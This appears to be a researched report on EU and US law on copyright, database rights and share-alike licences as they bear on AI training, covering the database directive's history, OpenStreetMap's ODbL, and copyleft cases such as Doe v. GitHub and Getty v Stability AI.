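The European Commission has not chosen between these approaches. It promised in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) to explore measures that would make licences easier to conclude, with payments that respect a work's market value. It is also studying a register of opt-outs that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. Such a register could identify copies of a photograph wherever they appear, which would fix one of the main weaknesses of opt-out notices on websites.

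The call for evidence closed on 25 June. A more detailed consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November and covered AI, live-event piracy, payments to musicians and scientific research, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a targeted legislative proposal could come in early 2027. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' organisations, expects the proposal in the first quarter of that year.

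National governments have pressed the Commission to act. On 17 November, eleven countries were calling for legislation, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Three days later, at a meeting of culture and media ministers, there were fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries, led by Germany, wanted the EU to oblige AI companies to pay creators. That principle leaves open whether the payment should be a levy or a licence fee. Any proposal would also need the approval of Parliament, which has already said that copyright owners must be free to refuse and to set their own price.

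## The European database right

In 1996 the EU adopted a new exclusive right over data, the database right, and it nearly attached a compulsory licence to it. The right protects the money and work that go into assembling a database. Its history offers some evidence on whether a new right leads companies to produce more data and whether competition law can replace a compulsory licence.

### What the right protects

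Copyright covers a database only if somebody made creative choices in selecting or arranging its contents. An anthology of the thousand poems an editor thinks everyone should read can qualify, but an alphabetical telephone directory doesn't, however much it cost to compile.

The database right was meant to fill this gap. *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996), known as the Database Directive, gives the right to makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. The maker, usually a company, can stop others from copying or publishing all or a substantial part of the contents, even if each item is a bare fact. The right lasts 15 years, but a substantial new investment starts a new term, so a database that its owner keeps updating may never lose protection.

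Lawful users may take insubstantial parts of a database for any purpose, and a contract cannot forbid this. But a crawler that copies 1,000 of a site's 200,000 job advertisements every day could have all of them after 200 days, even though it takes only half a per cent at a time. The directive forbids such repeated copying if it conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests.

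AI developers may have to deal with an additional rights holder under the database right, because the company that compiled a database may have rights in it separate from the authors' rights in the works it contains. The EU's exception for text and data mining covers both kinds of right, unless the owner opts out. Some open licences use the database right to attach share-alike terms to collections of facts.

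### The licence that lawmakers dropped

In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist* that an ordinary telephone directory had no copyright. The European Commission already worried that Europe produced far fewer databases than America, and the ruling made it realise that copyright would leave many valuable databases unprotected. Its 1992 draft of the directive therefore included a ten-year right against commercial copying of a database's contents.

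This right could have given a company that was the only source of some facts a legal monopoly over them, so the draft also contained a compulsory licence. *Protection for databases* (Beunen 2007) reproduces the revised version from 1993. It required the owner of a publicly available database to license the contents for commercial use, on fair and non-discriminatory terms, if nobody could create or obtain them independently. Arbitrators would settle disputes. The draft also required public bodies with a duty to collect information, and companies with a state-granted monopoly, to license their published databases.

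This licence was a remedy for monopoly, like the original American licence for songs, and did nothing about transaction costs. An applicant who only wanted to save time, effort or money would not have received one. The Commission gave the example of satellite data, which it suggested a competitor could get by launching its own satellite or buying from somebody else. The licence also excluded contents that had their own copyright. It might have given access to a database of weather readings, but not to a newspaper archive, so it would have been of little use for most of the material that language models learn from.

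The Commission's legal advisers thought the licence was premature, and the EU's Economic and Social Committee thought competition law was sufficient. In 1995 the Council, which represents national governments, deleted the licence. It argued that users no longer needed the licence because they could take insubstantial parts freely and would have new exceptions, including one for teaching and research. Beunen thinks that lobbying by database producers and a recent competition ruling, *Magill*, also influenced the decision.

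The Council strengthened the right at the same time, extending it to non-commercial copying and to databases of copyrighted works. The European Parliament had already secured a longer term of 15 years. As a safeguard, Article 16(3) required the Commission to report every three years on whether the right had harmed competition enough to justify "non-voluntary licensing arrangements". The Commission published its first evaluation in 2005 and its second in 2018.

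### Database production before and after

The 2005 evaluation used the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial guide to the world's databases, and an online survey of the European industry. According to Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, the directory listed 3,092 EU databases in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006) reports that Europe produced about half as many databases as the United States in 1996 and about a third as many in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on production.

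The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) continued the comparison to 2013, when the directory listed 4,684 European databases and 14,604 American ones. The Commission also received 113 responses to a public consultation and commissioned interviews and a survey with 171 responses. Most database owners in the survey said the directive had not influenced their decisions to invest. Experts said companies generally ignored the right when drafting contracts and turned to it only when a dispute arose. If so, the right was unlikely to have been an important reason for building the databases.

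The production figures are a rough measure. The directory counts a list of 500 vineyards as one database, and a collection of every court ruling in a country as one database too. It also cannot show how many databases Europe would have produced without the right.

Europe also had some protection before the directive. Britain, which had about half of Europe's online database market in 1992, already gave copyright to compilations that took enough labour, and that copyright lasted much longer than the directive's 15 years. The directive therefore shortened protection for many new British databases. The Commission had taken Britain's lead in databases as a sign that strong protection worked, but British companies also benefited from publishing in English.

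The timing is also weak evidence of the right's effect. The number of European databases fell after most countries had introduced the right, then rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, after the EU's Court of Justice had narrowed it. The Commission attributes the rise to databases moving online. The United States provides better evidence. After *Feist*, American companies had no copyright in the facts they collected, and Congress passed none of the bills that would have created a similar right. The American industry still kept its lead, so a large database industry can do well without such a right.

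The Commission considered repealing the right in 2005 but expected considerable resistance from the industry, and publishers insisted that the right was crucial to their business. The 2018 evaluation found little evidence of harm, and the Commission found no significant case in which the right had made data inaccessible. Among users with an opinion, 63.5 per cent thought the directive's costs outweighed its benefits, but users worried more about prices and contract terms than about the right. The right survived without proof that it worked, partly because it did less damage than its critics had feared.

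### How the courts narrowed the right

A 2004 ruling, *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, helped limit the damage. The Board organised British racing and spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, races and other information. It sued the bookmaker William Hill for using lists of runners on its betting website. The Court of Justice ruled that spending on drawing up those lists did not count towards qualifying for the right, which covers investment in finding and collecting existing data, not in creating new data.

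This excluded many of the databases for which the Commission had drafted the compulsory licence. An organisation that creates its own data is often their only source and usually has another reason to create them. Football leagues, for example, still draw up fixture lists without a database right. But Beunen notes that a sole source can qualify for the right if it invests enough in checking or presenting the data.

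An owner who loses the right can still refuse to share the database. In a 2015 case brought by Ryanair against a price comparison site, the court held that the directive's guarantees for users do not apply to databases it doesn't protect. The owner of an unprotected database can therefore use a contract to forbid users from taking even small extracts, if national law allows it.

The court narrowed the right again in *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021). Melons ran a search engine that indexed job advertisements on CV-Online's website and linked to them. The court accepted that this could involve copying and re-using a substantial part of the database. But CV-Online could stop Melons only if the search engine threatened CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment. National courts had to weigh that threat against the public's interest in access to information and new products.

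Under that test, training a language model on old job advertisements to teach it Latvian might not infringe the right, even if CV-Online had opted out of the mining exception. A chatbot that listed current vacancies would be more likely to infringe it, because people could use the chatbot instead of the site.

### Competition law as a substitute

The Council had expected competition law to deal with owners who abused their position. The *Magill* case had encouraged this view. Magill, an Irish publisher, wanted to produce a weekly television guide covering all the channels available in Ireland. Each broadcaster published a guide to its own programmes and used copyright to stop Magill from printing its weekly listings. The Commission ordered the broadcasters to license the listings, and the Court of Justice upheld the order in 1995.

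The second main case, *IMS Health*, concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies had helped develop the map and built their own systems around it, so a competitor struggled to sell reports based on a different one. The Commission ordered IMS to license the map in 2001, but a European judge suspended the order within weeks. In 2004 the Court of Justice explained when a refusal to license is illegal and left a German court to apply the test. Unlike *Magill*, the case did not end with the Court upholding a compulsory licence.

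Under this test, a refusal is illegal if:

1. The owner dominates a market.
2. The material is indispensable, meaning that there is no realistic alternative and that creating one would not be viable even for a business as large as the owner's.
3. The applicant wants to offer a new product for which there is potential demand.
4. The refusal would eliminate all competition in the market for that product.
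5. The owner has no objective justification for refusing.

The dropped licence would have been easier to obtain than one under competition law. An applicant would not have had to prove that the owner dominated a market or that customers might want the new product, and could have gone to arbitration without first proving an abuse. *Magill* took nine years, and the publisher had gone out of business by the end. Beunen therefore proposed bringing back the compulsory licence for published databases that are the only source of their contents, provided the applicant first tries to negotiate.

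Courts have since relaxed parts of the test. In 2007, in a case against Microsoft, an EU court accepted that a refusal could be illegal if it held back technical development, even if it did not block a specific new product. In 2025 the Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for some digital platforms designed for other companies to use. These rulings make it easier to challenge a large technology company than the older cases suggest, but a claimant must still show dominance and harm to competition.

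Courts also have to decide when the price of data is excessive. France's highest court ruled in 2001 that France Télécom could charge for its list of telephone subscribers, but not excessively if competitors could not do without it. After the British Horseracing Board lost its database case, a racing broadcaster challenged the price of the Board's data as abusive. The broadcaster won in 2005, but an appeal court overturned the decision in 2007.

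### The Data Act and connected products

Sensors make it harder to distinguish creating data from obtaining it. A tractor that measures soil moisture could be said to do either. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, avoids this problem by excluding such data from the database right. The exclusion covers data obtained from or generated by a "connected product", such as a car or a tractor with sensors, or by a related service (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 43 Data Act*). The right can still apply to other databases. Lawmakers explained that manufacturers might otherwise use the right to stop customers from getting or sharing their data (DATUREX). The Act limits the right without expressly amending the Database Directive (EU Law Analysis, 2024).

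The Data Act also revives part of the 1992 plan. If a farmer asks, a tractor's manufacturer must share the tractor's data with another business on fair and non-discriminatory terms, usually for reasonable compensation. But an AI developer wanting readings from a million tractors would need requests from their users, which brings back the transaction costs that a general licence is meant to avoid. The Act also bars the largest online platforms from receiving data in this way.

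### Consequences for training data

The record of the database right gives little reason to think that a new exclusive right would lead companies to assemble more training data. They can already protect a dataset by keeping it secret or restricting access by contract. An EU company that collects and checks web pages may also have a database right in the result. It probably would not have one in synthetic data from its own model, because it would be creating the data rather than obtaining them. It would still have a reason to produce synthetic data if they improved its products.

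The evidence applies less to authors and artists, because the directive rewards the companies that compile databases rather than the people who create their contents. An illustrator can't keep a public portfolio secret, and might publish more with a stronger right to refuse training. That possible benefit has to be weighed against the difficulty of removing the right if it doesn't work.

Competition law is a poor substitute for a general training licence. Very few copyright owners dominate a market, and a developer could rarely show that any one novel or news archive was indispensable. Most publishers also do not sell AI models, which makes it harder to argue that they are refusing a licence to keep that market for themselves.

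The argument is stronger against a company that trains its own models on a large collection and keeps competitors from using it. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google that includes YouTube's ban on other developers training on its videos. But people who upload videos to YouTube generally keep their copyright. Even if the Commission ordered Google to open the collection, other developers would need a copyright exception or permission from the videos' owners.

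## OpenStreetMap's share-alike licence for data

OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that volunteers have been building since 2004 by recording streets, buildings and shops in a shared database. Anyone, including companies, can use the data for free, but whoever publishes an improved version must let others use it on the same terms. OpenStreetMap uses the database right to keep its data open, whereas companies usually rely on that right to charge for data or keep competitors away.

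### Why the project changed its licence

OpenStreetMap started with a Creative Commons share-alike licence meant for creative works such as texts and photographs. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *We Are Changing The License* (2010) describes the problems this caused. The licence relied on copyright alone, which does not clearly protect data, particularly in the United States. It was also hard to tell how far share-alike extended. If a publisher printed the map in a book with other layers on top, share-alike might apply to the OpenStreetMap layer, the whole map or the whole book. Only the thousands of mappers could settle such questions. The licence therefore discouraged careful users, while a company that ignored it ran little risk.

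The old licence was also poorly suited to improving OpenStreetMap's data, because someone who published a map had to share the finished map but not the corrections they had made to the data behind it.

Many mappers wanted to drop all conditions. Others strongly opposed this, and some feared that a large company would take the data and release a better product. Another group liked the old licence because its vagueness made share-alike reach further. The OpenStreetMap Foundation, which publishes the data, worked with the Open Knowledge Foundation on a new share-alike licence, the Open Database License (ODbL). In December 2009, 89 per cent of the Foundation members who voted supported the change, with a turnout of 55 per cent.

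The ODbL relies on copyright, the database right and contract, which makes it strongest in Europe. The United States has no database right, and a contract generally binds only people who have agreed to it, so neither might bind an American developer who got the data from somebody else. Brexit has weakened the European protection too, because the Foundation is British and databases that British organisations have made since 2021 do not qualify for the EU's database right. Older databases keep the right for the rest of their term.

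### Asking every mapper

Mappers keep the rights in what they contribute, so the Foundation needed permission from each of them to relicense it. New mappers had to accept the new terms from May 2010, and existing mappers could accept them from August. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Implementation Plan* says the project also formally asked organisations that had donated large datasets for permission. *Growing agreement to CT & relicensing OSM Data* (2010) reports that by about October the project could relicense 55 per cent of the points on the map and 47 per cent of the lines.

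In February 2012 the project asked volunteers to contact mappers who had not decided on the licence change and to redraw work that it would otherwise lose. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Contact And Remap Campaign* (2012) forecast that 1.9 per cent of lines would probably not survive the change.

OpenStreetMap treated contributors' silence as refusal, whereas an extended collective licence treats it as consent. In July 2012 a program removed the work of people who had declined the new licence or never answered. OpenStreetMap's *automated redactions complete* (2012) reports that more than 99 per cent of the data survived, with the losses concentrated in Poland and Australia. The new licence took effect on 12 September.

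The overall figure probably understates the damage. One mapper commenting on the announcement pointed out that a footpath drawn with 200 points counts for much more in such statistics than a main road drawn with two. The mapper also thought most of the lost work came from early volunteers, who had mapped main roads and whole villages before leaving the project. Another reported large blank areas in Cairo. These are individual accounts rather than measurements, but one missing bridge can make a route planner fail even if 99 per cent of the map is intact.

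Mappers could not copy the missing roads from the old version, because its licence was incompatible with the new one. The dispute coincided with the largest waves of departures in the project's history.

Another change of licence should be easier, because the new terms let a two-thirds majority of active contributors choose a different free and open licence. A training dataset with thousands of contributors would need a similar clause from the start if its maintainers might later want to change its rules on AI.

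### What people make from the map

The licence, which Open Data Commons publishes, imposes different duties depending on what someone makes from the data.

| Category | Map example | Duties on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative database | A delivery company corrects street names and adds missing house numbers | Release the improved database under the ODbL |
| Collective database | An app combines the unmodified map data with a separate database of hotel prices | Keep the map data under the ODbL; the hotel prices can have any licence |
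| Produced work | A publisher prints a tourist map | Credit OpenStreetMap and offer any derivative database behind the map; the printed map can have any licence |

Whether a database is derivative or collective depends on how its data fit together. Williams Mullen's *OpenStreetMap Publishes Collective Database Guidelines (Examples Included)*, a law firm's summary of the Foundation's guidance, includes as one example of a collective database two datasets that do not refer to each other. An app that used its own list of restaurants to fill gaps in OpenStreetMap's list would be extending the data, so it would probably create a derivative database.

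Without the duty to offer the database behind a produced work, the delivery company could keep its corrections on its own servers and show customers only images of the improved map. Under the ODbL, publishing the images counts as public use of the database behind them. The company must offer users either the whole database or a file of its changes, which can include the method that produced them. If it provides this online, it may not charge for it. If only the company's own staff use the improved map, it doesn't have to share anything.

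### Is a trained model a database?

Suppose a developer takes two million building outlines from OpenStreetMap, adds 100,000 of its own, and pairs them with satellite images to train a model that finds buildings. The combined outlines are a derivative database. It is less clear how the licence applies to the model's parameters.

The best argument for calling the parameters a derivative database is the ODbL's broad definition of the term, which covers "any other alteration" of a substantial part of the contents. Extraction can also take any form. If the parameters are a derivative database, the developer would have to release them under the ODbL, even if most of its training data came from elsewhere. But a derivative database must itself be a database, which the licence defines as a systematic collection of individually accessible material, and nobody can look up a particular house among the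 parameters. The argument for a derivative database is stronger for a chatbot that has memorised thousands of addresses than for a building detector, which mostly learns what roofs look like from above.

A trained model is a poor fit for the category of collective database, because training mixes its sources instead of keeping them as independent databases. The category could describe a folder that holds an unmodified copy of the map next to a copy of Wikipedia.

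Treating the model as a produced work is more plausible, because it is made from the data. The licence's examples are images, audiovisual material, text and sounds, but the list is open. However, the definition's phrase "a search or other query" fits drawing a map better than training a model. On this reading, the developer could sell the model on any terms, but would have to credit OpenStreetMap and offer the training outlines to anyone who received the model. Competitors might find the outlines more useful than the model, since they could correct the outlines and use them to train their own models. The licence does not settle whether the developer would also have to release the satellite images, which often belong to somebody else. The developer could argue that the images are a separate database.

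The model might also fall outside the licence. If it retains only general patterns, it may contain no substantial part of the map. The ODbL leaves legal exceptions intact, so a developer may be able to rely on the EU's text and data mining exception. The EU Court of Justice's 2021 test would require the Foundation to show that the use threatened its chance of recovering its investment, which would be difficult for an organisation that gives its data away.

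Members of the project disagreed from early on about whether a model trained on its data is a derivative work. *Loc2Vec*, a 2018 mailing-list thread, was about a model that turns the map of a place into a short list of numbers. One member compared the result to a very low-resolution image of the map. Another, Mateusz Konieczny, was surprised that anyone could think the model was not a derivative work.

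In April 2019 the OpenStreetMap Foundation's licensing group suggested that training datasets are "clearly derived databases" and that models are produced works (*Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2019-04-11*, 2019). The *OpenStreetMap Attribution Guideline* (2021), which the Foundation's board adopted two years later, gives the example of a model that finds buildings. The training dataset is a derivative database if it includes a substantial part of the map, and the model's documentation must credit OpenStreetMap. The licence does not cover the model's predictions unless someone uses the model to recreate a substantial part of the original data. The Foundation added that condition because an "overtrained" model can reproduce its training set.

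Unlike the 2019 wording, the adopted section does not classify the model itself as a produced work. It also leaves open whether people who download a model can demand the training dataset. Under the licence, they apparently can if the model is a produced work. But a developer that keeps the model on its own servers and publishes only predictions would apparently not have to share anything, which reopens for models the loophole that the ODbL closes for map images.

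The guidance has no formal legal force and covers only the scenario the Foundation had discussed most often. A language model trained on the map data along with billions of web pages raises harder questions, including how much of the training data the developer would have to offer.

A compulsory licence for AI training would override the ODbL's conditions. Critics of India's plan give the same warning about share-alike terms in general. The ODbL waives royalties from compulsory schemes where the law allows it and reserves them elsewhere, so the Foundation might at least receive some money in those places.

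### Enforcement by email

The OpenStreetMap Foundation depends on volunteers to enforce the licence. Its *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2026-05-11* (2026) lists open complaints dating back to 2021. One delivery company had not replied to an email. Another, Evri, had acknowledged in March that its map lacked a credit, but had not answered a follow-up in April. The working group wanted to send its next message from an official address, but had none set up that its members could use.

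The most serious case involved Dopper, which makes water bottles. In 2025 a French mapper complained that the company had added more than 130,000 water taps to Google Maps and appeared to have copied them from OpenStreetMap. Every tap the mapper checked had identical coordinates on both maps, even where the tap no longer existed. Dopper did not respond to the group's letter, so the group contacted Google. By May 2026 Google seemed to have removed Dopper as a source, but the group was still trying to reach the company about sharing the tap data it had obtained elsewhere.

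A similar breach would be harder to detect in a trained model. A building detector draws new outlines from new photographs, so it would not normally repeat the telltale errors. The developer should have shared the training dataset, but could keep it on its servers without outsiders knowing it existed.

Most of the complaints in the minutes are about missing credits, which anyone looking at a map can see. In one case, a seller offered about 40 uncredited map images on Adobe's stock photo site, and the group decided to request their removal. It would not have objected if the seller had credited OpenStreetMap, because the images are produced works. The mapper laznik (2024) estimates in *The OSMF License Charade* that around 10 per cent of websites using OpenStreetMap's map images have faulty credits. This is a personal estimate, and it does not cover how often companies publish improved data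 without sharing them.

### Companies that share and companies that hesitate

Critics of the ODbL argue that it discourages useful work. lxbarth (2014) summarises a legal white paper by Kevin Pomfret with case studies of legitimate uses that the licence impedes or complicates. The case studies show what kinds of obstacles exist, but not how many companies gave up on such uses.

A company cannot buy an exemption from share-alike either. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence and Legal FAQ* explains that the Foundation cannot grant one because it has promised contributors to release the data only under a specific licence. The company would need permission from each mapper whose work it wanted to use. For most uses, this brings back the transaction costs that the standard licence was supposed to remove.

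The Overture Maps Foundation, which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom founded in 2022, offers better evidence of how companies respond. It combines open map data from many sources into standard datasets. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the foundation prefers permissive licences, which let people keep their improvements private. But four of its six datasets (buildings, transport, administrative boundaries, and basic features such as land and water) carry the ODbL because they include OpenStreetMap data.

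Share-alike therefore works when the data are valuable enough. These companies could afford to make their own maps, but they accepted terms they would rather avoid. The transport dataset even includes data from TomTom, a commercial mapmaker, according to the Overture Maps Foundation's *Attribution and Licensing*. Microsoft releases its own machine-generated building outlines under the ODbL.

The companies have kept other data separate. Overture's dataset of shops and other places, which includes contributions from Meta and Microsoft, has permissive licences and contains no OpenStreetMap data. The ODbL allows this separation, so share-alike has not opened up all the data the companies use alongside the map.

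Some mappers also doubt that Overture supports the licence wholeheartedly. In *On Overture's Avoidance of the ODbL*, jacobwhall (2025) complained that Overture's website described the data as "generally" permissive and mentioned the duty to credit OpenStreetMap only as an example. Overture later addressed many of these concerns. In a reply to the post, Tom Lee pointed to a clause of the ODbL under which someone who passes on the data is not responsible for making others comply. If an AI developer got the map from Overture and broke the licence, the Foundation, not Overture, would have to pursue the developer.

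### Sharing the data but not the model

The Linux Foundation, which hosts Overture, has written a share-alike licence that deals with computer analysis more directly. Under the sharing version of its *Community Data License Agreement*, anyone who publishes the data or an improved version must keep the same terms, but the agreement places no conditions on the "Results" of computational analysis. A developer could train a model on the data and then keep the model secret, sell it or give it away, without crediting the source or offering the training dataset.

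Results may contain only a minimal part of the original data. A model that memorised much of the dataset could therefore not be covered by this freedom, so the agreement reduces the uncertainty about models but does not remove it.

Overture prefers the permissive version, which also drops share-alike for the data. The table compares both versions with the ODbL and with CC0, a Creative Commons waiver that gives up all rights as far as the law allows.

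| Terms | Publishing an improved dataset | Releasing a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| ODbL, with the Foundation's guidance | Same licence | Credit the source, and possibly offer the training dataset |
| Community Data License Agreement, sharing | Same licence | No duties, unless it contains more than a minimal part of the data |
| Community Data License Agreement, permissive | Include the licence text | No duties |
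| CC0 | No duties | No duties |

Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts, chose CC0. It launched in October 2012, a few weeks after OpenStreetMap adopted the ODbL, and now has more than 100 million entries. A largely volunteer project can therefore grow very large without share-alike. OpenStreetMap may still have needed it, because automated programs created many of Wikidata's entries, and a complete street map may be easier for a competitor to resell.

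The choice of licence also affects what a project can collect. Wikidata cannot import large parts of OpenStreetMap, because it would have to pass on conditions that CC0 does not contain. OpenStreetMap has to check the licence of every source it imports, and the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence Compatibility* says that new custom licences appear at "a surprising cadence". An AI developer that merged hundreds of open datasets into one would have to make the same checks. If two of those datasets had incompatible share-alike licences, the developer could not publish the result under either.

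## Copyleft code and text in AI models

Share-alike began with software. The programmer Richard Stallman wanted everyone to be free to study and change programs, and in 1989 he published the GNU General Public License (GPL) to stop companies from turning free code into closed products. Anyone may copy, change or sell a program under the GPL, but whoever distributes a changed version must put it under the GPL too and supply the source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit. This requirement is called copyleft. The core of the Linux operating system is licensed under the GPL, and Wikipedia's text is under a similar Creative Commons share-alike licence.

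AI developers train on both copyleft code and copyleft text. *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence* (Luth, 2024) reports the Wikimedia Foundation's claim that all large language models have learned from Wikipedia's text. Many of these models are closed products, which is what Stallman wanted to prevent.

### Permission with conditions

Copyright forbids copying a program without permission, and a copyleft licence gives permission to anyone who meets its conditions. People who break the conditions lose the permission and infringe copyright. An American appeals court confirmed this in 2008, in a dispute over software for controlling model trains. But people who don't need permission can ignore the conditions. A critic may quote a Wikipedia article in a magazine without putting the magazine under an open licence. By their own terms, the Creative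 Commons licences do not apply where a copyright exception covers the use.

Suppose a programmer publishes a calendar program under the GPL, and a company trains a coding model on it along with a million other projects. To argue that the company must release the model under the GPL, the programmer has to show three things.

1. The company needed permission to copy the program for training.
2. The model, or the code it generates, is an adaptation of the program.
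3. The company distributed the model or that code.

If any of these is missing, the company owes nothing under the licence.

### Whether training needs permission

In the United States, whether copyleft terms apply to AI training depends on fair use. Copyleft authors have a weaker case against fair use than novelists whose books developers took from pirate sites, because anyone can lawfully download copyleft works.

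EU copyright covers even brief copies in a computer's memory. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024), a University of Amsterdam study funded by Open Future, concludes that developing a model is likely to involve copying under this rule. A developer therefore needs either a licence or an exception.

The EU's text and data mining exception may cover training on copyleft code and text. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises Advocate General Szpunar's November advice in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar thinks the exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works, but he called some of his views on training provisional.

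If the judges agree, a developer can train on Wikipedia without accepting its licence, unless the editors have opted out. Creative Commons has said its licences alone do not count as an opt-out.

### Whether a model contains its training data

Even where training needs a licence, share-alike terms apply to the model only if it contains part of the licensed work. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that it usually doesn't. A finished model runs without its training files, so the share-alike terms normally don't carry over to the stored model.

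Very short fragments could restore that link. The EU's Court of Justice has held that 11 words of a newspaper article can be protected if they reflect the author's own creative choices. A two-second sample of a recording can be protected too, unless a new recording changes it so much that listeners would not recognise it. But an owner would struggle to prove that a model contains such a fragment, particularly without access to the training data. A judge could instead require the developer to prove that the model doesn't contain it. Szkalej and Senftleben think developers would find this hardest for famous works, which a crawler probably collects many times.

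In November 2025, a British and a German court reached opposite conclusions about what models contain. The British case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reports that the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British law also forbids importing an infringing copy, and Getty still argued that the model was one because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

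The judge accepted that an intangible thing can be an "article" under this rule (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). Getty still lost, because the judge found that the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works".

A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. It granted an injunction and damages. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the ruling, objects that the judges relied on selected screenshots and drew much broader conclusions from them about whether training is legal.

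The two courts looked at different models and different evidence, so both could be right about the facts. A language model that reproduces a whole chorus has evidently stored it in some form, but an image generator that has learned what a beach looks like may not have stored any particular photograph.

Getty has appealed, arguing that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who gave permission to appeal saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. If Getty wins, copyright owners could block a foreign-trained model in Britain without proving that it had memorised their work. A copyleft author could then demand an open release as a condition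 of settling, even if the model is not an adaptation of the author's work.

American courts have generally rejected claims that a model is a derivative work simply because a developer trained it on copyrighted material. According to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), they had not yet decided whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorised. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases. He and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract from the model. Courts would therefore probably not find a copy of the calendar program in a model unless thousands of other projects had copied the program.

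Memorising a share-alike work may not bring the whole model under the work's licence either. Creative Commons share-alike applies to adaptations, such as a translation of a Wikipedia article. If a publisher includes the unchanged article in a book of essays, it has to credit the article and keep its licence, but the other essays can have any terms. A model that has memorised the article word for word may resemble the book more than the translation. The GPL reaches further, because it covers a whole program that incorporates GPL code, but it was written for ordinary software, where a programmer can point to the lines that came from elsewhere.

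### Generated code and text

Comparing a model's output with the original work is easier than searching the model's parameters for that work. In 2022 a group of programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, over Copilot, a paid tool that writes code. The companies had trained Copilot on GitHub's public projects. The complaint includes examples of Copilot reproducing the programmers' code almost exactly, without their names or licence terms.

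The programmers relied mainly on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms. They did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. The section allows damages of at least $2,500 per violation, and most courts apply it even if the owner never registered the work.

The trial judge dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The judge later dismissed the claim about missing names and licences, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the names and licences, rather than removing anything from an existing copy.

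This reasoning sounds odd for output that is almost identical to the original, since somebody who retyped the calendar program without its copyright notice would still have copied it. But the usual remedy for such copying is an ordinary infringement claim, which was not before the court. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), by an industry group that supported GitHub in the case, acknowledges that the ruling does not protect all AI-generated code. Similarity can still be evidence that someone removed the information from a copy.

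The programmers had also argued that the companies stripped out this information when they prepared the training data. The court refused to consider that theory because the programmers had forfeited it, so another plaintiff could still try it. Two claims for breach of contract remain. The court might be able to decide them without deciding whether a model is an adaptation, but the companies could argue that they never needed the licences and so never accepted them.

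If Copilot reproduces a long GPL function and a user sells a product containing it, the user has distributed GPL code, perhaps without knowing it. GitHub offers a filter that compares suggestions with public code, about 150 characters at a time, and blocks those that match.

Chatbots that look up documents may come closer to ordinary copying than models that rely on training alone. Szpunar advised that such a chatbot can infringe a press publisher's right if its answer repeats an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer that only restates the facts would not infringe it. If a similar test applied to Wikipedia, its share-alike terms could cover an answer that closely follows an article, but not one that only gives the date of a battle.

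### Models that stay on the server

The duties in the GPL start when someone distributes a program. A company may change a GPL program and run it on its own servers for paying customers without sharing the source code. Customers of many commercial models likewise send prompts and receive answers but never get the model. Even if such a model were an adaptation of the calendar program, its developer could keep it closed. A variant called the Affero GPL closes this gap for software by requiring companies to offer the source code to people who use a modified program over a network.

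A programmer who can show all three things would still not normally get a court order making the company open the model. The company would have infringed copyright, for which courts usually award damages and order the infringer to stop.

Companies have sometimes released source code under the mere threat of such an order. In 2003 Linksys released the source code of a popular wireless router after programmers complained that it contained GPL code, and volunteers used the release to write new router software. An AI developer would have more to lose. If it had spent $100 million training a model, paying damages for one calendar program would be much cheaper than publishing the model for competitors to use for free.

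### The choice for open projects

Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that open projects must choose between two policies. The first is to support broad copyright exceptions, which let everyone, including universities and volunteers, train on their work but leave share-alike with little force. The second is to reserve their rights and offer a new licence that permits training in return for share-alike. Such a licence could require developers to share the model, the output or both. To cover output, developers would have to pass the condition on to their customers by contract, and those customers would have to do the same with theirs.

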